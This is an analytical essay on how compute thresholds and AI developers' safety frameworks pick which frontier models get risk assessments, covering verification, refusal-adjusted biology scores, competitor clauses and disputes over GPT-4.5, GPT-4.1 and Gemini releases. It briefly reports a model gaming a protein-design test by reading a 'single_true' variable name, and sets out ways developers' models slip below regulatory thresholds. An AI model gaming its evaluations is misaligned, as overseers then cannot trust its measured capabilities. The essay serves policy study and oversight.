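The number of models above the thresholds is growing quickly. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, a few months after Grok 3 passed 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch's projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 20 months, which is enough to cover the gap between the European and American thresholds.

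These figures are the usual argument for raising the threshold. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The argument for lowering it is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would lower California's threshold to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

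Those who would raise the compute threshold and those who would lower it are both reasoning correctly, but from different aims. The threshold has to rise as everyone's training runs grow if the law is meant to cover only the few leading developers, but it has to fall as training becomes more efficient if the law is meant to cover every model with a certain level of ability. An agency that can update the threshold but has no stated aim could justify moving it in either direction.

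### How well compute tracks ability

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate has continued, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP three years ago would now need about 4.4 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, but even at 14 months the same model would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold in the American laws.

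This objection is weaker if the aim is to find the leaders, since they benefit from the same improvements. A company that learns to train twice as efficiently will usually train a better model rather than use half as much compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends the approach, relies on this pattern of larger training runs producing more capable models.

Leading developers don't all use similar amounts of training compute. Bommasani and colleagues named eight noteworthy frontier models of March 2025, including Grok 3, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. DeepSeek's technical report on R1's base model lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 3 used at least 30 times as much. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters and would have needed about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, several times what developers were typically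 reporting. So California's expert group considered at least two models frontier that were probably far below both legal thresholds.

Distillation makes this gap easier to exploit. The Center for Data Innovation points out that a developer can derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. If the same company made both, regulators will at least know about the company because of the large model. But a company that trains a small model on outputs from another company's model, bought through an ordinary subscription, may never come near a threshold.

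Reasoning models raise a separate problem because none of the thresholds counts inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model. These models work through a question at length before they answer, and they often do better when they can work for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately. A model trained with only 10^24 FLOP might match it by making many attempts or reasoning for longer.

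California's count includes the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the compute used to run the model after training. If the mid-sized model writes 10,000 tokens to answer a question, it uses about 8 × 10^15 operations. A user who wants a better answer can have it try a thousand times and pick the best. That takes about 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the training total, so many people besides the developer could afford it, and the model's legal status stays the same however much they spend.

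Adding inference to the threshold wouldn't be simple. A developer can't know at release how long its customers will run the model, and most customers will use it for easy questions. A regulator could set a standard amount of inference compute for testing, but then it would be measuring what the model can do rather than counting operations.

Other known ways around the thresholds include fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of old models and expanding a trained model into a larger one. Ansari takes these from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer may have good commercial reasons for each, so models will fall below the thresholds even if nobody is trying to evade the law.

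### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept these problems. They argue that compute should be used to select models for closer examination, and that the findings should determine what happens next. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes using the threshold to trigger tests and risk assessments, whose results would help determine the safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) also treats the threshold as a filter rather than a measure of risk. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as filters, and that governments shouldn't rely on them alone.

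This is a good argument, because somebody has to decide which models to test before there are any results. Testing every model for its ability to help build weapons would be very expensive, and nearly all of them would turn out to lack it. Using a compute figure to set most models aside costs little.

A compute threshold used as a filter can select a harmless model, in which case the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, or miss a dangerous one, which may then not be tested at all. The second mistake is usually much worse, so the threshold should be low, and there should be another way to catch the dangerous models it misses. Epoch AI's projection of 200 models is then less alarming, provided that the first round of tests is cheap and harmless models can leave the system quickly.

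The EU comes closer to this design than the American states do. Its threshold is lower, and it has procedures for exempting a model above the threshold or adding one below it. In California, the duties apply directly once a model crosses the threshold, and the law has no procedure for reviewing a model below it, however capable it is. SB 53 does require large developers to assess catastrophic risks themselves, which is a kind of closer look.

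California's legislators knew that the line would miss some models. They acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may be needed then (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### Regulating developers instead of models

Another approach is to regulate companies instead of individual models. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes this for the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. A company might qualify by spending more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on compute. The paper compares this with American regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. A bank's regulator can ask about a new product without waiting for it to cross a threshold.

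The approach handles several of the cases above better than a threshold for each model does. If one company makes both the largest model and the distilled one, it is responsible for both, and the regulator doesn't need to decide whose compute produced the synthetic data. The company is also covered while it uses a model internally, and it gains nothing by splitting a training run into smaller projects.

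Whether regulating by company works depends on how the law picks the companies. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. DeepSeek was small by those measures and still built a very influential model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could also look small by some of them, yet a giant retailer that is only experimenting with AI would be covered. Annual spending on AI avoids the retailer problem because it ignores the rest of the business. It is less useful for catching a small company that cheaply distils someone else's model.

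SB 53 combines a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the developer. A company faces the strictest duties only if it meets both, so a large retailer avoids them unless it also trains an enormous model. But a start-up with no revenue also avoids them, however much compute it uses, and so does a rich company whose model is efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold. A law that covered developers meeting either condition would miss fewer such companies, but it would also burden more companies overall.

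A developer-based law would still have to specify which of a company's models need testing. A large developer may train hundreds of models a year, most of them small experiments. Without a rule for choosing among them, the developer will decide which ones deserve expensive tests.

How much leeway the current laws leave is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among California's initial choices. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The same reasoning counts against a fixed compute threshold, which is a highly prescriptive rule.

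### Who does the counting

Developers supply the compute figures for all of these thresholds. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the US government, under its earlier federal rules, had an independent technical way to check whether a figure was accurate or whether the developer had disclosed every relevant training run.

Bommasani and colleagues think outsiders may find compute harder to verify than test results, because they can repeat a test but may need to monitor the developer's chips to check a compute total. They also point to New York City's earlier law on automated hiring tools, which let organisations decide for themselves whether it applied to them. When an employer published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was breaking the law or had concluded that the law didn't cover it. A developer that doesn't disclose its training compute leaves outsiders with the same uncertainty.

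Outsiders can estimate training compute themselves, with varying success. If a developer publishes the number of active parameters and training tokens, the formula gives a good estimate for the main training run. Many developers publish neither, and a partial disclosure can be misleading. For example, DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active. Using the total in the formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and wrongly puts the model above the EU threshold.

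If an outsider can estimate both the number of parameters and the number of tokens to within a factor of two, the errors multiply, so the compute estimate could be four times too high or too low. With that much error, the outsider can settle only two of the six cases that come from comparing the three models in the table with the EU and California thresholds. The largest model is certainly above the EU threshold, and the distilled one is certainly below California's. The other four cases are uncertain, including whether the largest model is frontier in California, where it exceeds the threshold by only a fifth.

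Another way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieved, and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, perform about 6.9 × 10^25 operations. If the run actually lasted 150 days, the total is 1.04 × 10^26, which is enough for the model to count as frontier in California. Reporters and analysts can often find out roughly how many chips a company has, but they are less likely to know how long it used them for a particular model.

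A regulator with access to records could do much better. Cloud companies already log the type of chips each customer uses and for how many hours for billing, and Ansari rates these records as ready for use in monitoring. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to disguise the work. Counters built into the chips would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 chips already have some, but they were designed for debugging and can be tampered with. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

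Billing records are therefore the most practical check for now, at least for developers that rent their chips. They help much less with developers that own their data centres. xAI trained Grok 3 on its own cluster in Memphis, so a regulator would have had to ask xAI for the records.

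## How developers' safety frameworks choose which models to test

A developer's own safety framework can cover a model that falls below every legal threshold, because the company chooses the scope. The company also applies the scoping rule and can rewrite it. It has much more freedom in applying the rule when the trigger is a phrase like "significant increase in capability" than when it is a calendar date, which leaves little room for argument.

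### From fixed triggers to judgement

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied testing to effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in training methods. A model trained with twice the computation and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but changed the interval to six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements.

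Outsiders could check the three-month interval from dates alone, but to check the fourfold increase they would have needed to know how much computation Anthropic had used and how much its methods had improved.

In February 2026 Anthropic rebuilt its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around Risk Reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months. Version 3.4 (2026) keeps this design. A Risk Report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause harm and what safeguards are in place, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. One report can cover several models, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers unreleased ones.

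Regular reports make it harder for a company to avoid an assessment by arguing that a new model is only slightly better than the last. But a model finished just after one report may go unassessed for months, until the next report, unless Anthropic assesses it separately in a system card.

Anthropic has also used one of its own models as a fixed reference point. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities, and it later published one for Opus 4.6. Rivals' progress doesn't change this threshold, but Anthropic still decides which models clearly exceed it.

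Google DeepMind's framework has also moved away from numerical triggers for testing. In May 2024, the company aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, it assesses a new frontier model before the first external release. Later versions of the model need another assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

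Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft first runs its most advanced models on ordinary benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering. Models that perform at the frontier then get deeper tests for dangerous abilities. Meta's framework, from the same month, covers its most advanced models. Meta starts from particular catastrophes and assesses how much a model would help someone cause them. xAI's August 2025 framework relies more on preset pass marks, such as answering fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information.

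OpenAI has two frameworks with different scopes, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). The table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Framework | What leads to a full assessment | Who decides inside the company | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Regular reports covering its models | Company leadership, with outside review in some cases | Risk Reports, with redactions |
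| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A deployment that could plausibly reach a new capability threshold | An internal advisory group on unclear scope; the chief executive or a delegate on release | Results for "major deployments" |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Californian and European legal definitions | Company leadership, advised by the same group | Model reports and system cards |
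| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | First external release, then material improvements | Internal governance bodies | Model cards and reports on leading Gemini models |
| Meta, February 2025 | Being among its most advanced models | Senior decision-makers | Model cards and research papers |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Frontier-level results on general benchmarks | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Evaluations and the model's risk classification |
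| xAI, August 2025 | Preset tests of its models | Designated "risk owners" | Benchmark results for major releases |

Microsoft's filter is the closest to a rule that an outsider could apply, at least once the model is available, because many of the benchmarks are public. But someone at Microsoft still has to decide what score counts as frontier.

### OpenAI's two scopes

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical ability if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

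Section 3.2, "Testing scope", covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. OpenAI lists four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system, even one for internal use only, that substantially advances what its AI can do;
- any change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights (the trained parameters), that makes earlier reports out of date;
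- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

Under the general rule, OpenAI has to predict, before running the tests, whether a model could plausibly reach a threshold. The first example covers every frontier model for external release, but OpenAI doesn't define "frontier model" there. It names o1 and o3 as examples, so anyone applying the rule to a different model has to decide whether it is similar enough to them.

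The example about updates and distilled models has a related problem. OpenAI can discover an unexpected increase in capability only by measuring the model, but its framework guarantees the standard tests only for models already in scope. The company could use ordinary benchmarks or staff reports as a first check, but an outsider would need to know what that check was to judge whether it was likely to catch an increase.

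When the scope is unclear, the final decision belongs to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The group only makes recommendations on safeguards and deployment, and company leadership can act without it. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

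In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for release for major deployments, but it makes no similar promise for models it decides are out of scope. Its Safety Advisory Group must document its decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary of test results and recommendations. The public might therefore see nothing about an excluded model, even though OpenAI has a written explanation.

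The Frontier Governance Framework avoids some of this uncertainty by adopting the legal definitions. It covers frontier models under California's law and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI contrasts this with its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

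A model can fall under the legal framework but not OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, or the reverse. The hypothetical mid-sized model from the discussion of compute used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the EU's threshold, so the legal framework would cover it. But if it were weaker than OpenAI's existing models, the company might see no plausible chance of it reaching a new capability threshold, and the Preparedness Framework might not cover it. The distilled model used only 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the legal framework normally would not cover it, but the Preparedness Framework should if the model proved surprisingly good at laboratory work.

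The two documents also set different standards for how bad the harm must be. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would therefore count under the legal framework but not under OpenAI's definition. The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

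The legal framework also requires OpenAI to decide every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the European code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception makes sense if the new model arrives on time and gets a full report, but the framework makes no provision for a delayed release.

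### How a company decides that a model has reached a threshold

OpenAI uses proxy tests, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, because it can't directly test whether a novice could use its model to make a biological weapon. The tests are mostly automated, and each has an "indicative threshold", a preset score indicating that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

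OpenAI set the pass mark for several biology tests near the 80th percentile of human experts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virologists took one test, 19 scientists took another and 12 took a third. With only 12 experts, two or three people's scores largely determine the 80th percentile, so a slightly different group could have produced a noticeably different pass mark.

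The advisory group then reviews the results. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it hasn't reached the capability threshold and recommend no further action. Otherwise it can find that the model has reached the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. The group considers the scores in making its finding, but also uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

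Developers have good reason not to let test scores decide automatically, because scores can overstate what a model can do. In one protein-design test, OpenAI didn't tell the model how many of the five candidates were correct, but some early versions worked it out because a variable name in the test environment included the phrase "single_true". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because the model had already learned about some of the flaws.

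But judgement also makes the finding harder to reproduce. Astra passed three of the four indicative thresholds for High biological capability, once OpenAI had adjusted for refusals. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two other models in the same family, each passed only two in OpenAI's published results. OpenAI made the more cautious choice and treated all three models as High, but it could have rated Sol and Luna below High without breaking any rule in the framework.

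The finding on Astra's hacking ability needed even more judgement. To count as Critical, a model must find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas while it attacked a browser and an operating system. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, then took another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, which had stronger protections. It compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

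The security company Irregular also tested Astra and found serious new flaws, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Somebody had to judge whether all this evidence amounted to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company decided on 7 August 2026 that the model might be Critical. Its *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

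Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends heavily on judgement, although part of it is numerical. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would have seen without significant help from AI.

If a normal year would triple both training compute and the efficiency of methods, effective compute would grow ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Once AI is doing much of the research, nobody can observe what a normal year would have brought, so Anthropic has to estimate it. Anthropic also has to judge whether automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly explains much of the difference.

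*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both can be true because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's research. But someone who read only the card would have missed the more important finding.

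### Counting refusals as successes

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it harder to measure what the models know. A model that declines to answer a question about a laboratory procedure may lack the knowledge or may be following that training. OpenAI reports both the original scores and adjusted scores that count refusals as correct answers. For some tests, the adjusted scores also give credit for cautious answers that don't fully address the question.

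| Test for High biological capability | Original score | Refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the result on only one test, which covers tacit knowledge, the kind people usually acquire through hands-on experience. Astra's original score on the 60-question test is equivalent to 38 correct answers, and the adjustment adds 16.

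SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. If we apply that method here, Astra got 38 of the remaining 44 questions right, or 86%. Its score is therefore 63%, 86% or 90%, depending on how we treat the refusals.

Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 missing questions right to reach the 80% threshold. That seems likely if they were similar to the ones it answered. But it may have refused the most specialised questions, which could also be the hardest. If it had guessed at random among the four options, it would have got about four more right and scored 70%.

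Whether to count a model's refusals as failures or successes depends partly on which mistake would be worse. If a company counts them as failures, it could miss a dangerous ability that someone later unlocks by getting around the refusals. If it counts them as successes, it could add safeguards to a model that doesn't need them. OpenAI counts them as successes, which is sensible for a safety trigger because missing a dangerous ability could lead to many deaths. This is also a value judgement, and others might weigh the two risks differently.

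The same adjustment would be a bad choice for ranking models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's very large jumps on these tests to safety training rather than greater ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, treats the other biology results as a reason to lower its estimate of the model's general ability.

Refusals could also affect which models OpenAI tests. It didn't require separate tests for Critical capability in biology for GPT-6 Luna, because Luna scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for High capability. If a company compares models using scores that aren't adjusted for refusals, a model that refuses more often will look weaker and may not be tested further. An outsider checking the decision would need to know which scores the company used.

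A better solution is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses. The Preparedness Framework calls for this, and OpenAI used such a version in several of the Critical tests. However, the training that reduces refusals may also change what the model can do. On one protein test, the version that rarely refuses scored 0.35 while the ordinary model scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher score.

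xAI's pass mark treats refusals in the opposite way. A model passes by declining to answer restricted questions, so the behaviour that raises Astra's adjusted score would help a model pass at xAI. The two companies are measuring different things. OpenAI's test is about what a model could do if its safeguards failed, while xAI's is about how the model behaves with its safeguards in place.

### When a rival releases something riskier

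A company's safeguards do less good if people can get the same dangerous help from a competitor, so several frameworks take competitors' actions into account.

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

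The last condition limits a race to the bottom. Suppose we could rate safeguards from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't respond by dropping to 3, because it would then be less protective than OpenAI. But if a third company with no such clause released a similar model with safeguards at 1, both could move down towards 2. The least careful developer would then determine how far the others could lower their safeguards, except where the other conditions prevented it.

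OpenAI itself judges whether those conditions are met. It is especially hard to judge whether weaker safeguards would "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, because many small increases can add up, as in the Frontier Model Forum's example of risk creep.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix commits Anthropic to staying in line with the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI, by contrast, starts with its full safeguards and may relax them if a rival is careless.

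Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, although the 2024 version had an exception in a footnote. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

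The explanation is reasonable, but every developer can use it. If each company waits until it is confident that the others will follow stricter rules, all of them may keep weaker ones even though they would prefer the stricter ones. Somebody has to make the companies' conduct visible enough for them to trust each other.

Anthropic did add an internal check on its reliance on rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve a report if the decision to proceed rested partly on marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what already exists. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. Anthropic has changed some of its governance procedures since version 3.0.

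It is safer for a company to let competitors' releases influence its safeguards than its assessment of what its own model can do. OpenAI measures how much its models help with biological weapons compared with tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release doesn't make OpenAI's model look less capable. Meta's 2025 framework reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could more easily conclude that its model falls below that level if a rival already offers the same help.

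### The case for letting developers decide

The argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that they can examine a model during training, test versions without safeguards and compare the results with those of earlier models. They also employ many of the people who know how to interpret the tests, and they can act within days. An outside body would have less information and might delay harmless releases or rely on rules that new methods had made outdated.

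Developers can act faster than most regulators. OpenAI first judged on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and then extended its monitoring to all uses of the model with tools. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while California's legislature has to pass a bill to change the state's compute threshold.

Still, companies can share their access. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of Astra without refusals, and Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August Risk Report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. So outsiders with enough access can reach a different view from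 the company's on a difficult finding, though Anthropic controlled the access and could redact non-public information from the review.

Expertise is also more widely spread than the argument suggests. OpenAI relied on outside scientists for several of Astra's biology tests and surveyed 14 external experts when setting preliminary scores for some of the Critical ones. A company also can't guarantee that its expertise will stay in one place. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

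*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so every developer could have scored much higher by adopting what its competitors already did.

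These scores measure written policies, and a company may test its models more carefully than its policy requires. But outsiders can hold a company only to the written policy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that readers have to look in the system cards to learn about the tests.

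The argument's weakest step is the assumption that developers will use their advantages impartially. Finding that a model has reached a threshold can lead to extra computation and delays, which a company may avoid by not looking too closely at a borderline model. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the activity it monitors. In August it also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

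Despite this conflict of interest, developers don't always choose the convenient answer. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though Irregular's results gave it some room to argue otherwise, and Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold while preparing to sell shares to the public. Both decisions count in the companies' favour, but they concern models and risks the companies had already decided to assess. Outsiders can't count the models a company quietly left out of scope, so a good record on published findings reveals little about how it decides what to assess.

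Anthropic's own policy includes an argument against leaving the final decision to developers, which is that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The policy concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate.

The remaining concern is that outside review takes time. METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the July date of the models it covered, and the UK's AI Security Institute didn't have time to finish some of its tests of Astra. Waiting for outsiders before every release could cause serious delays, but developers can make the first decision quickly and let someone else review it later. OpenAI's advisory group already has to record its decisions and reasons, so giving a reviewer its records on the models it left out would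 take little extra work.

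## Disputed cases in which developers judged their own models

In early 2025 OpenAI said two of its new models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, were not frontier models. It still published a full safety report for GPT-4.5, but none for GPT-4.1.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, calling it its largest and most knowledgeable model yet. In the system card published that day, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", explaining that it had no new frontier abilities compared with the company's earlier reasoning models and scored below o1, o3-mini and the deep research agent on most tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI deleted the quoted sentence hours later, and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, could find no clear reason for the deletion. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a commentary on the launch, confirms that the sentence is missing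 from the updated card.

Labeling the model "not frontier" made no visible difference to the testing. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests throughout training and again on the launched model, and METR had access to an earlier version for seven days. The Safety Advisory Group rated the model medium risk, partly because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI thus reported a limited form of the ability that frontier rules are meant to catch in the same document that said the model was not frontier.

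OpenAI may have wanted to lower expectations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", and two former employees told Kahn that the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5.

Whether GPT-4.5 was frontier depends mostly on which models it is compared with. OpenAI compared it with reasoning models that were all less than six months old. The current definition from the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI co-founded, would exclude those models as too recent. It would also exclude GPT-4o, which GPT-4.5 beat by a wide margin on several benchmarks. GPT-4.5 would almost certainly have been frontier under that definition. Under the Seoul wording, the answer depends on whether one strength is enough. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than even the later o3, and it answered 78% of a set of factual questions about people correctly, against 55% for o1. But early users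 found it weaker at mathematics, coding and logic.

A compute threshold would probably have covered the model too, although the European and Californian duties had not yet taken effect. OpenAI didn't publish the model's size, but Kahn cites outside estimates of as many as 4 or 5 trillion parameters. If it had 4 trillion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have needed to use only 3% of its parameters for each token to cross the European threshold, and about 28% to cross California's.

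OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said the model outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said the next day that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get its own system card (safety report). TechCrunch noted that safety reports are fairly standard among AI labs.

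OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways to interact with a model and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence. OpenAI had released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so its explanation relied on a model the public couldn't use when GPT-4.1 came out.

The company also promised to publish its internal safety tests more often and launched a Safety Evaluations Hub, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported. The hub is a web page of test results, including how often models produce harmful content, let users bypass their safeguards, or invent facts. This was an improvement because it gave the public some results for models without their own cards. But at launch the hub didn't cover the biological and hacking abilities in the Preparedness Framework, which are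 the main reason to care whether a model is frontier.

OpenAI published the current version of that framework on 15 April, the same day as the spokesperson's statement. Leaving out GPT-4.1 could be consistent with it if the company saw no plausible chance of the model reaching a High threshold, which seems likely for a model weaker than o3. But OpenAI also promises in the framework to publish results for "major deployments", and a model offered to ChatGPT's paying customers sounds like one. The Forum's definition would probably have included GPT-4.1, at least on coding, since it would have been compared with models from April 2024 or earlier.

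Outsiders couldn't use compute to settle the question. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on disclosure, gives OpenAI a zero on training compute for o3 and o4-mini, its flagship models that month.

### Experimental, updated and unreleased models

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" version, without a model card. The company said it had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The card appeared about three weeks after the launch. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

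The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about whether a model the public could already use counted as released, not whether it was capable enough to be frontier. The Seoul commitments make no exception for experimental models, so Google had to assess the risks before deployment. But they set no deadline for publishing a model card, so Google's delay broke a norm more clearly than it broke a written rule.

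xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and safety researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. It published a card in August. xAI had advertised Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly claim that the model was behind the frontier. Any comparative rule would have covered it on that description. At the time, though, xAI's own safety framework was still a draft made up largely of placeholders.

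A February 2026 dispute about Google's "Deep Think" mode was harder to settle. Deep Think lets a Gemini model reason for longer. On 12 February, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes what happened when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations.

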